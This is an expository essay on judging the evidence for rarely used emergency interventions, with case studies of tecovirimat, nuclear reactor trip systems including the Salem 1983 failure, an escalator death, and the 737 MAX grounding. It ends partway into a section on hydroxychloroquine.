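| Direct | The effect is too large for plausible confounders to explain. It follows at the right time and in the right place. A larger dose has a larger effect, and stopping the intervention reverses it. | The person could not breathe for a minute and breathes within seconds of the food coming out. |
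| Mechanistic | A biological, chemical or mechanical process explains the effect. | Air cannot pass the food, and can pass once it has gone. |
| Parallel | The claim fits what else is known, other studies repeat the result, and similar interventions have similar effects. | Removing other objects also works, and so does cutting an opening below the blockage. |

Some of the guidelines deserve more weight than others. *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, a later reassessment of Hill's list, found little use for coherence and analogy. It also warned that confounding can easily produce a dose-response relationship. In a study of coffee and lung cancer, for instance, the heaviest coffee drinkers might also be the heaviest smokers.

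Under this classification, doctors had mechanistic evidence before the arrhythmia trial but no good direct evidence about deaths. A pilot study of about 500 patients had tested only whether a larger trial was feasible. Doctors arguably also had some parallel evidence, because drugs called beta blockers improved survival in similar patients. But Maloney notes that beta blockers apparently did not do this by suppressing premature beats, so the parallel was misleading.

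### Whether a causal claim needs both correlation and mechanism

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a cause requires evidence both of a correlation, meaning that the outcome is more common with the supposed cause than without it, and of a mechanism that could produce the outcome. Their main reason is that two things are often correlated without one causing the other. Places with more storks may have more births, for example, but there is no known way for storks to cause births. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2014) similarly argue that evidence of mechanisms should be considered alongside evidence of correlation, not ranked below it.

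Hill's own work provides some support. He designed the first major randomised drug trial, which tested streptomycin for tuberculosis, and patients who received the drug did better. According to *Protocol*, the plan for a systematic review of face masks, Hill still did not consider the drug's effectiveness established, because the bacteria could become resistant to it. Knowing about resistance gave him reason to expect that the benefit might not last.

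Howick objects that doctors have accepted many treatments based on comparative studies alone. They used aspirin for pain for a century before anyone identified how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how general anaesthesia works. Patients can also die while doctors wait for a mechanism. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis showed that antiseptic hand-washing reduced deaths from infection after childbirth, but his colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it. Russo and Williamson cite the same story as evidence that doctors require a mechanism, but Howick replies that it illustrates why they should not.

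A trial of prayer is a harder case for Howick. In 2000 Leonard Leibovici randomly divided 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996 into two groups, and had someone pray for one group. The patients in that group had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays. Almost everyone would reject the result because no known mechanism lets a prayer change the past. Howick thinks one can reject it without that argument, because the differences were tiny, mortality was similar in the two groups, and Leibovici might have picked the favourable outcomes from a longer list.

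Those criticisms are fair, but most people would have disbelieved the result before they knew about them. A better explanation for their disbelief is that knowledge of mechanisms affects how probable a claim is before anyone runs a study. If the chance that such prayers work is one in a million, and the result is 100 times as likely if they work as if they don't, the result raises that chance to only about one in 10,000. The claim that aspirin works didn't start with such a low probability, because a pill could relieve pain in some undiscovered way without contradicting anything we know.

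Williamson told Howick that he had misunderstood the thesis. On Williamson's reading, it requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, which a randomised trial can provide. Howick replies that this is circular if the only evidence for the mechanism is that the treatment had an effect. If Williamson's reading is right, the thesis does not discredit aspirin, but it also adds little to the ordinary advice to rule out chance and confounding.

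The other half of the thesis is harder to apply to a rarely needed intervention. If knowing the mechanism is never enough without a correlation, nobody could establish that an unused emergency measure works. Howick's goitre example suggests a less strict rule, that direct tests of the uncertain steps can replace a test of the whole chain. Engineers do something similar when they test the parts of a safety device separately.

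### The Animal Rule

Regulators could not test a nerve gas antidote by poisoning volunteers, and could not wait for enough attacks to run a trial. The US FDA (2002) therefore issued the Animal Rule, which allows it to approve a product on evidence from animals, without a human trial of whether it works. This is a full approval, unlike an emergency use authorisation, which is temporary and requires less evidence of benefit.

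FDA's *Animal Rule Approvals* explains that the rule covers only products for serious or life-threatening conditions caused by lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances. The rule applies only when human trials of effectiveness would be unethical and field trials, which would study people exposed by accident or attack, would be infeasible. FDA's *Animal Rule Summary* adds that companies cannot use the rule if the product could be approved by another route.

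Within that scope, the agency can accept animal studies as evidence of effectiveness only if they meet all of these conditions:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents or substantially reduces it.
2. The product works in more than one animal species whose response should predict the human one. One species is enough if it is a sufficiently well-understood model for humans.
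3. The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people want, generally survival or the prevention of major illness.
4. Scientists understand how the product moves through the body and acts on it, in animals and humans, well enough to choose an effective human dose.

FDA's *Animal Rule Information* says that the animal studies must be adequate and well controlled, and that companies must still demonstrate safety in humans. Healthy volunteers can usually take part in the safety studies, because these don't require poisoning or infecting them. The regulation also requires the company to study the product's benefit in people if an emergency makes that feasible and ethical.

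These conditions guard against some of the mistakes behind the arrhythmia drugs. A company could not satisfy the third just by showing that its product corrected a laboratory measurement, without checking whether the animals lived. Requiring a second species reduces the risk that a result depends on a peculiarity of one species. Researchers can also randomise the animals, so confounding need not be a problem within the studies.

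The weak point is the inference from animals to people. In Howick and colleagues' terms, the animal results are parallel evidence, and knowledge of mechanisms has to link them to humans. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) argue in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* that people often overlook the difficulties of using mechanisms in this way. One difficulty is that we could be sure a drug works in people as it does in monkeys only if we already knew how it works in people, which is what we were using the monkeys to find out. The link is easier to trust for an antidote that binds a poison in the blood than for a drug whose success may also depend on the immune system and the stage of an infection.

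### Tecovirimat, from smallpox to mpox

Smallpox meets the rule's description of a threat that nobody can study in patients. The last natural case was in 1977, but governments still prepare in case someone releases the virus. In 2018 the FDA approved the antiviral drug tecovirimat (Tpoxx) to treat smallpox. The drug blocks a protein that this family of viruses uses to spread between cells. The approval relied heavily on studies of infected primates (Sylvia, 2026, *Study Observed No Clear Benefit of Tecovirimat in Clade II Mpox Patients*). The monkeys in the main studies had the mpox virus, a relative of smallpox, and many more survived with the drug than without it.

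Mpox then spread widely, which let researchers test the drug in people. They ran separate placebo-controlled trials for clade I and clade II, the two main branches of the virus.

| | Clade I trial | Clade II trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults and children in hospital in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 412 adults in several countries |
| Treatment | Tecovirimat or placebo for 14 days | Tecovirimat (275) or placebo (137) for 14 days |
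| Main result | Lesions healed no faster | Illness resolved no faster |
| Other findings | Serious adverse events in 5.1% on the drug and 5.0% on placebo | No evidence of less pain or faster clearance of the virus; severe adverse events in 4% on the drug and 3% on placebo |

*Tecovirimat for Clade I MPXV Infection* (2025) reports the clade I results, and *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients*, from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, describes the patients. *Tecovirimat for the treatment of mpox* (2026) reports the clade II results, and CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes* gives the numbers in each group. The clade II investigators stopped enrolling patients in December 2024, after an interim analysis showed no effect on healing or pain, according to ACTG (2026), the network that ran the trial.

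The results do not show that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the unvaccinated people who caught it, so a drug could do much more good there than in an illness from which most patients recover. The monkey studies measured survival, but the mpox trials could provide little evidence about it. If 2% of patients die without the drug, a trial would need about 4,600 people to have a good chance of detecting a halving of the death rate. Treatment might also work better soon after exposure, before lesions appear. 2 Minute Medicine's *Smallpox therapy tecovirimat not efficacious in treating clade II mpox* adds that the clade II trial did not test higher doses or compare the drug with placebo in people with weakened immune systems.

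Still, the fact that the trials concerned a different virus is not a good reason to dismiss them. The case for approval already assumed that results with the mpox virus in monkeys could predict results with smallpox in people. Anyone who accepts that inference should also accept that the mpox trials are relevant, and they are a closer match in one respect because the patients were human. A drug that stops the virus from spreading between cells might be expected to help people clear it sooner, but the clade II trial found no sign of this.

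The more surprising the trial results would be if the drug worked against smallpox, the more they should lower our confidence that it does. Suppose someone was 70% confident that the drug worked against smallpox. They thought the mpox trials had a 50% chance of disappointing results if it did, because the diseases differ, and a 95% chance if it didn't. After seeing the disappointing results, they should be about 55% confident. Someone who thought that a drug that worked against smallpox would almost certainly speed healing in mpox would have to lower their confidence much further.

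## Testing safety devices that are almost never used

Regulators approved tecovirimat without a human efficacy trial, because there were no smallpox patients to enrol. Engineers who build emergency devices can observe real emergencies, but they may have to wait decades for one. They therefore trigger the device artificially, count how often it fails, and argue that it would perform about as well in a real emergency. The strength of that argument depends on how closely the tests resemble a real emergency and how much of the response they cover.

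### Sample sizes for rare harms

Suppose a disaster happens once in every 10,000 unit-years, where a unit-year is one person, machine or plant observed for a year. Investigators randomly give half of the units a safety device. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the device works as well as they think. If the yearly disaster rate is *p* without the device and *q* with it, the usual normal approximation gives the number of unit-years in each group as:

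n = 7.85 × (p + q) ÷ (p − q)²

| Disasters prevented | Unit-years per group | Expected disasters without the device | Expected disasters with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 470,000 | 47 | 24 |
| 90% | 107,000 | 11 | 1 |
| 99% | 81,000 | 8 | 0.1 |

A trial of a device that prevents 99% of disasters needs to be about a sixth as large as a trial of a device that prevents half of them. Greater effectiveness than that hardly reduces the size further. Even a perfect device would need about 78,000 unit-years per group, because investigators have to wait for about eight disasters in the control group before they can be confident that the group with the device wasn't lucky.

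A trial of 500 chemical plants, half of them with the device, would take more than 300 years to detect the 99% reduction and nearly 1,900 years to detect the 50% reduction.

### Randomising only when an emergency occurs

Most units in a trial of a rarely used safety device never have an emergency, so following them is largely wasted effort. Investigators can instead wait for an emergency and randomise at that point. In the British epinephrine trial, for example, ambulance crews enrolled 8,014 people whose hearts had already stopped. If one person in 1,000 has a cardiac arrest outside hospital each year, investigators who enrolled healthy people in advance would have had to follow about eight million of them for a year to collect as many cases.

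This greatly reduces the number of units to enrol, but it doesn't make emergencies more frequent. Suppose an emergency arises once in 1,000 unit-years and one in ten ends in disaster without the device, which gives the same disaster rate as before. By the same approximation, investigators would need about 73 emergencies in each group to detect a 99% reduction. Those 146 emergencies would take 146,000 unit-years to occur, only slightly fewer than the 162,000 in the two groups of the ordinary trial. Ambulance services see enough emergencies because they serve millions of people, but the owners of a few hundred plants don't.

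A randomised trial would also require someone to withhold the device in some emergencies. No operator would let a coin toss decide whether to shut down an overheating reactor, for the reason Worrall gave about the inflamed appendix.

Simulation removes both obstacles. Engineers can create as many emergencies as they like and withhold the device without hurting anyone. They can also run the same emergency with and without the device, and so observe the counterfactual outcome directly. But errors in the simulator affect every run. If its designers have wrongly assumed that a valve closes in two seconds, more runs will not correct the error. People in a drill also expect trouble, and probably respond faster than they would in an unexpected emergency.

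### Failure on demand and the rule of three

Engineers usually estimate how often a safety device will be needed separately from its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it won't work when needed. They can measure this probability by testing the device repeatedly, without waiting for a disaster.

If a device fails each test with probability *p*, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. So after *n* tests without a failure, the failure probability is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. To show that a device fails less than once in 1,000 demands, engineers therefore need about 3,000 tests without a failure. If the device fails once during testing, they need about 4,700 tests in total.

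Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations on more than 30 patients with no complications. The same calculation gave the upper limits on the lodged bead's background rate.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, and treating it as an estimate can lead to mistakes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such limits to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. Suppose a buyer compares an old device that has passed 3,000 tests with a new one that has passed 100, and neither has ever failed. The upper limits are 0.1% and 3%. If the buyer reads these as failure rates, the new device will seem 30 times worse, when the limits differ only because it has had fewer tests. The paper recommends using everything else known about the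 device, such as the record of similar ones.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, points out that the rule also assumes independent tests with a constant probability of failure. Many real tests break this assumption. A computer program given the same input 3,000 times will usually do the same thing each time, so the repetitions amount to one test. A technician who cleans and oils a valve before each test learns only how a clean, oiled valve behaves.

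### The record of reactor trips

Nuclear engineers have unusually good records of one emergency device. A reactor trip, or scram, stops the nuclear reaction by dropping control rods into the core. In Westinghouse reactors, sensors measure conditions such as temperature and pressure. When enough sensors give readings past a limit (often two out of four), two separate sets of electronics each signal a circuit breaker to open. Opening either breaker cuts the power that holds up the rods, and they fall.

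The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) study *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System* covers American Westinghouse reactors from 1984 to 1995. They had 1,845 unplanned trips, and the protection system as a whole never failed. The table shows what the NRC concluded from that record and from larger bodies of evidence. The first two upper limits come from the rule of three, and the last two are the NRC's own.

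| Evidence | Estimated failures on demand | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,845 unplanned trips | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 600 |
| The same trips and 3,262 routine tests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Failure rates of individual parts | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 17,500 |
| The same, if operators can also trip the reactor by hand | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 71,000 |

For the first two estimates, the NRC counted zero failures as half a failure, as Glasziou and colleagues did for the bead. For the others, it built a fault tree, a diagram of all the combinations of broken parts that would stop the system from working, and filled in the failure rate of each part. These rates could be measured because the parts had failed often enough. But nobody could check the result by waiting for the whole system to fail, because confirming a rate of 1 in 45,000 would take about 136,000 demands without a failure, or 320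 years at the pace of 1984 to 1995.

The second row depends on treating a routine test as a real demand. For this, the NRC required that analysts be able to count the demands and link them to particular parts, and that the demands come reasonably close to real conditions. Unplanned trips met both requirements for the breakers but not for the sensors, because the records did not show which sensors had reached their limits in each trip.

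No frequent test exercises the whole system. A monthly test feeds artificial signals into the electronics but doesn't reach the coils that open the breaker. Another test opens the breaker with pushbuttons. Technicians move the control rods slightly every month, but time a full drop only when the plant refuels or every 18 months. Together these tests cover nearly everything, but they could all miss a fault that appears only when the parts work together. The NRC's judgement that the tests resemble real demands seems reasonable for a breaker, whose main task is simply to open. It would be harder to defend for a device whose task varies from one emergency to the next.

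Two earlier estimates of the failure probability differed by a factor of nearly 40, mainly because analysts disagreed about which reactors and which failures were relevant. One estimate, from the 1970s, was 3 in a million, based on 110,000 trips without a failure, 75,000 of them on naval reactors. The other was 110 in a million, based on a failure at a German reactor in about 700 reactor-years.

Testing can take safety equipment out of service. The NRC assumed that each set of electronics would be unavailable for two hours every other month for testing and maintenance, or about 0.14% of the time. That is four times the failure probability of the least reliable single card. Engineers therefore can't make up for the lack of real demands by testing constantly. Those demands have also become rarer, as unplanned trips fell by about 90% over the 12 years. This was good for safety but left less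 evidence about the trip system.

### Failures with a shared cause

In the 1960s, nuclear engineers thought a reactor would fail to shut down automatically in an emergency less than once in a million years, because the design contained many duplicate parts. An advisory committee objected in 1969 that a single cause could disable several duplicates at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

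Each of the two sets of electronics in the Westinghouse design has one card that signals its breaker to open. The NRC estimated that a given card fails on 0.034% of demands. If the two cards failed independently, both would fail about once in nine million demands. The NRC estimates that both fail from a shared cause once in 100,000 demands, nearly 90 times as often, and this accounts for almost half of the whole system's failure probability. Shared causes of all kinds account for about 95% of that probability.

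A third identical card would help much less than multiplying the failure probabilities suggests, because whatever disabled the first two would probably disable the third. A backup that works differently is more useful. Testing each card separately can't reveal a shared weakness, however many tests the cards pass.

The estimate for the cards is uncertain. The records contain only one case in which both failed together, in 1989. Maintenance workers caused it while the plant was shut down and found the fault before restarting, so the NRC left it out of its main calculation. The figure of 1 in 100,000 therefore relies heavily on how often other duplicate parts failed together.

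### Salem, February 1983

On 25 February 1983, the water in a steam generator fell too low during the startup of Salem Unit 1, a Westinghouse reactor in New Jersey. The automatic system signalled the reactor to shut down, but neither trip breaker opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, according to NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983). NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983) gives 25 seconds.

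Each breaker had two ways to open. The automatic signal cut power to an undervoltage coil, but the mechanism attached to this coil had stuck in both breakers. The manual signal also went to a second device, the shunt coil, which still worked. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance, which affected both breakers even though they were supposed to back each other up.

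The same thing had happened three days earlier, on 22 February, but an operator pressed the manual trip at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so the reactor shut down as expected. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* says control room indications and computer data showed that the breakers had not responded to the automatic signal, but workers missed this and restarted the plant. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then.

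Anyone who judged the system by whether the reactor stopped would have counted 22 February as a success, because the operator had compensated for the broken device and so hidden the fault. An average failure rate can also mislead. For those three days, the chance that Salem's automatic trip would fail was close to 100%, whatever the rate across the industry.

Earlier warnings included a failed test of one breaker at the Salem plant in August 1982 and a trip in January 1983 that went ahead with only one of the two breakers working. Single breakers had also stuck at four other plants, and Westinghouse had recommended regular cleaning and light lubrication in 1974. Each of these failures had been harmless because one working breaker is enough. They were better evidence that both breakers could stick than that having two worked, although they looked like proof of the latter when treated as isolated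 faults.

The NRC then required the automatic signal to operate the shunt coil as well, and ordered plants to test the two mechanisms independently. Separate tests matter because a manual trip signals both coils, so the breaker opens even if one mechanism has seized. Houston's *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* describes the owner's plan to test each undervoltage coil every 31 days with a simulated automatic signal.

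At a meeting about the NRC's findings, W. Kerr asked how adding a different mechanism for tripping the reactor would fix poor maintenance and poor management. The question was fair, because people who neglect one mechanism may also neglect another. Maintenance had also caused four of the five failures of the electronic cards recorded up to 1985. But later data suggest that the changes to the breakers and their maintenance worked. The NRC's estimate for a single breaker fell from 4 failures in 1,000 demands before Salem to about 0.3 in 1,000 afterwards.

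The clean record of 1,845 trips begins in 1984, the year after Salem. The NRC started there because engineers had since changed the breakers. This is defensible, but an analyst who drops every failure once its cause is fixed will always end up with a clean record. The estimate then applies only to undiscovered causes of failure, and only if the fixes last.

The operators' two successes in two attempts are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. On 25 February the reactor was also at relatively low power, so the operators had more time than they might have had in a worse emergency.

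### From detection to a safe state

At Salem, people completed a task that a machine had begun. Most emergency interventions similarly depend on a chain of steps. Someone or something has to detect the danger, decide to act and activate the device, which then has to halt the process and leave it in a safe state. The chance that the intervention works is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

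| Step | Chance of success | Chance for the whole chain if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the danger | 95% | 76% |
| Decide to intervene | 80% | 90% |
| Activate the device | 98% | 74% |
| Halt the process | 99.9% | 72% |
| Reach a safe state | 97% | 74% |

The whole chain works 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.97 = 72% of the time. An engineer who tested only the halting mechanism would correctly report that it failed once in 1,000 demands, yet the intervention would fail more than once in four. Making the mechanism perfect would raise the total by less than 0.1 percentage points, while getting people to decide correctly 95% of the time, instead of 80%, would raise it to 86%.

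Suppose each of the five steps has passed 300 tests, so the rule of three puts an upper limit of 1% on each failure probability. If the steps fail independently, the upper limit for the whole chain is also about 1%, because 300 clean tests of every step are exactly as likely as 300 clean tests of the whole chain. Adding the five limits would give 5%, but *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits this way makes the answer more pessimistic than the intended 5% significance level.

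Assuming that a backup is independent can greatly overstate its benefit, as the reactor study shows. The NRC assumed that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand 1% of the time if the trip signals reached the control room. An independent backup with that failure rate would cut the system's failures by a factor of 100, but the NRC calculated that the operators cut them by a factor of only four. They can't help if the rods or breakers jam, and if most of the signals fail to reach the control room, the NRC expects them to miss the emergency half the time.

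### The escalator in Somerville

It is much harder to test whether people will decide to act than whether a breaker works. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt dangerous machines and AI systems, describes a case in which bystanders failed to stop a machine. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his clothes, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

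The two people who pulled at him had clearly noticed that something was wrong, so the failure came when they had to decide to stop the escalator or find out how. They may not have seen the button, or may have thought that only staff could press it. The button worked when somebody used it, so a maintenance log would record one demand and one success, and even thousands of successful tests of the button would not have predicted what happened.

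Two other cases near Boston went better. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports that in June 2026 passers-by stopped an escalator that had trapped someone by their loose clothing, and rescuers freed the person unhurt. In July, the Davis escalator caught a second rider. The person ahead pressed the stop button, and the victim escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026).

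Perez notes that the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons before the second accident, and that someone stopped the escalator within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but news of the death could have had the same effect, and the second victim had another rider close by. This is a historical control with one case before the campaign and one after. The authority could learn more, without waiting for another accident, by putting larger signs in randomly chosen stations and staging mock entrapments with actors to test whether riders press the button.

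A more conspicuous button has a drawback, because an emergency stop is abrupt and can throw riders off their feet. Some escalators have a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brings them to rest over about a metre and a half. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its emergency buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and injure people. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

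### When an abrupt stop causes the accident

Stopping an escalator is usually much less dangerous than letting it run. Perez explains that this is often untrue of a chemical plant, because a refinery or reactor vessel holds hot, pressurised material that may be partway through a reaction. An emergency stop that cuts the power or closes a valve without regard to that can cause the accident the operator was trying to prevent. The reaction can run out of control, or the pressure can burst something and release toxic or flammable gas.

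Suppose a reaction gives off heat and a pump circulates the coolant. Cutting power to the whole site stops the pump, but the chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting. The operator has to stop feeding in new material first and keep the coolant flowing until the vessel is cool. Nuclear reactors have a milder form of the same problem, because the fuel keeps producing heat after the control rods drop.

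Plants therefore shut down in a planned order. Perez describes several layers of protection, starting with an operator's response to an alarm. If that fails, an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state, with relief valves and physical containment as further backups. American rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", whereas anybody may stop an escalator. Machinery standards also distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

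Engineers have to test whether a shutdown brings the plant to a safe state, as well as whether the valve closes. If one abrupt closure in 500 causes a dangerous release, at least one shutdown in 500 will be dangerous on average, however reliable the valve. The tests have to start from the conditions in which someone might need to stop the plant, because a plant that is idling during a scheduled test may tolerate a sudden halt that would be disastrous at full pressure.

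Someone may also tamper with the device between the tests and the emergency. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The rule of three assumes that the failure probability stays constant, but the attackers were trying to change it. Even 3,000 tests without a failure before the break-in would have given no assurance about the controllers afterwards.

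## Acting before the evidence is complete

Even when a safety device is well tested, an operator has to decide when to use it, often with only weak evidence that anything is wrong. How much evidence is enough depends partly on the consequences of a mistake. Someone who smells smoke in a cinema should leave, although the same smell would never be enough to convict a person of arson. A person who leaves by mistake only misses the end of a film, while a mistaken conviction could put an innocent person in prison for years.

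### A rule for intervening

A simple rule compares the expected benefit of intervening with the cost. Intervene when:

(chance of danger) × (chance the intervention works) × (loss averted) > cost of intervening

"Danger" here means that the loss will happen if nobody intervenes. Suppose the loss would be $10 billion and intervening costs $50 million. The cost is 0.5% of the loss, so intervening is worthwhile if the two chances multiply to more than 0.5%.

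| Chance of danger | Chance the intervention works | Product | Expected loss averted | Intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 6% | $600 million | Yes |
| 1% | 80% | 0.8% | $80 million | Yes |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% | $30 million | No |
| 0.4% | 100% | 0.4% | $40 million | No |

If the device always works, the operator should use it even when the chance of danger is barely above 1 in 200. About 199 of every 200 such interventions would be unnecessary, so a long run of false activations doesn't prove that the operator was too quick to act. If intervening cost $5 billion, the chance of danger would have to exceed 50% to justify it, and the same evidence would fall far short.

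The cost has to include any accidents the intervention might cause. If one emergency stop in 500 causes an accident as bad as the one the operator fears, that adds $20 million to the expected cost of each stop and raises the threshold to 0.7%.

### Waiting, pausing and reversing

An operator can also wait for better information. In the second row of the table, acting at once has an expected gain of $30 million, which is the $80 million of averted loss minus the $50 million cost. If a test could show within a day, without error, whether the danger is real, the operator would pay for the intervention in only 1% of cases, and the expected gain would rise to $79.5 million, provided nothing went wrong during the wait. The test is worth almost as much as the intervention costs, because it nearly always shows that the intervention is unnecessary.

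Waiting is risky because the danger may strike before the result arrives. If a real danger has a 10% chance of striking that day, the expected gain from waiting falls by a tenth, to about $71.6 million. Acting at once is better only if that chance is above about 62%.

A temporary pause may be better than either. Suppose pausing for the day costs $2 million and blocks the danger as effectively as the full intervention would.

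| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Intervene fully at once | $30 million |
| Keep running and wait for the test | $71.6 million |
| Pause, then decide after the test | $77.5 million |

The pause has this advantage only if somebody can and will end it. Officials may keep a temporary measure for years if nobody has specified what evidence would end it, or if they expect more blame for lifting it too soon than for keeping it too long. A permanent step needs stronger evidence than the simple rule suggests, because whoever takes it gives up the chance to act on what they learn later. An operator who would intervene whatever a test showed should not wait for the test, because no result would change the decision.

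### Whether an imagined loss can justify anything

One objection to the rule is that anyone can justify an intervention by imagining a big enough loss. If someone claims that a machine has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing $10 quadrillion of damage, the expected loss is $100 million, and spending $50 million to switch it off seems worthwhile. Doubling the imagined loss would justify spending twice as much, without any new evidence. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging.

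One reply is that people who propose a probability should be able to say what evidence it is based on, such as the record of similar machines or tests of each step towards the disaster, and what observation would lower it. A chance of 1 in 1,000 that nobody can rule out is only an upper limit, not an estimate. Officials who act often can also check their estimates. If they give each of 1,000 alarms a 1% chance of being real, about ten should be real. If only one is, they are spending ten times as much as they thought for each disaster they prevent.

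The other reply is that the harms of intervening count equally. Leaving the machine on might cause a remote catastrophe, but so might switching it off, perhaps because a hospital or a power grid depends on it. If both losses are $10 quadrillion, intervening is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 200 million. Nobody has evidence that precise, so the decision should depend on the ordinary costs and benefits.

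These replies do not justify ignoring every small probability. If good evidence supported a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion, it would be reasonable to spend up to $1 billion on a measure sure to prevent the loss. The replies are harder to apply to an unprecedented danger, because there is no record to check a probability against. The lack of a record is not evidence of safety, so the best anyone can do is examine the steps that would lead to the disaster and test as many as possible.

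### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led the plane's MCAS software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines how pilots should respond to such a fault, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem.

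Whether this interim measure would work therefore depended on pilots responding correctly within seconds, and there was reason to doubt that they would. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's later report has a section on a ten-second test scenario, involving a Boeing test pilot, that was labelled "catastrophic". Its section on the FAA's risk analysis is headed "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

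A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, and regulators had to decide within days whether to ground the rest.

| Date in 2019 | What regulators knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | An Ethiopian Airlines MAX had crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. | The FAA and other US officials supported the Ethiopian investigation. |
| 11 March | Two planes of a new model had crashed soon after takeoff within five months. Nobody had established a common cause. | China grounded its MAX planes. The FAA did not. |
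| 12 March | The evidence was much the same. | European regulators suspended flights. The FAA still saw no basis for a grounding. |
| 13 March | Satellite tracking and wreckage suggested similarities between the crashes. | Canada barred the planes, and the United States followed within hours. |

The FAA had maintained that it had no data showing the planes were unsafe, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets* reports that more than 40 countries had acted by then. Most acted before the new satellite and wreckage findings, so they seem to have been willing to ground the planes on weaker evidence. American, Southwest and United were the last airlines still flying the model, according to AINonline's *US Grounds Remaining Boeing Max 8s and 9s* (2019).

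The new evidence on 13 March consisted of wreckage that indicated how the Ethiopian plane was configured just after takeoff and refined satellite data that gave a clearer picture of its flight path. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) describes the wreckage evidence as analysed that same day. In its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the FAA concluded only that the similarities warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". The law lets the head of the FAA issue immediate orders on finding an emergency related to air safety, so he did not have to prove that the planes were defective.

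A rough calculation suggests that the decision was closer than it looks in hindsight. The crashes were 132 days apart. If a shared fault kept causing crashes at that rate, three more days of flying worldwide had about a 2.3% chance of causing another. US airlines flew roughly a fifth of the planes, so the chance that one of theirs would crash was about 0.45%. Suppose a crash costs $2 billion, mostly in lives, and the chance of a shared fault on 10 March was 50%. Grounding the US planes for three days would avert an expected loss of about $4.5 million. At 300 flights a day, that is $5,000 per cancelled flight, which might not cover the cost to the airline and its passengers.

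The assumptions are crude, and the calculation leaves out the effect of a third crash on public trust in flying. But it does show that the evidence of 13 March could at most have doubled the expected benefit of grounding, even if it had made a shared cause certain. If grounding was clearly right on 13 March, it was probably at least close to right on 10 March. The FAA could reasonably have argued that a grounding would cost too much, but a lack of proof that the planes were unsafe was a poor reason to wait.

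The order was also easy to limit and reverse. Planes already in the air could complete their flights, and airlines could get permits to move empty planes or carry out tests. The FAA committed to lifting the order once it was no longer needed to address an emergency, and did so in November 2020. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists the conditions for returning the planes to service, including four design changes, a sensor test and a readiness flight for each plane. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) reports that the episode had already cost Boeing billions of dollars by September 2020. A reversible measure can therefore still be very expensive if the investigation finds a real fault that takes a long time to fix.

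### Authorising hydroxychloroquine for covid-19

In March 2020 doctors had no proven drug for covid-19. On 28 March a federal agency that develops drugs for public health emergencies asked the FDA to authorise two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for emergency use. The FDA agreed the same day.

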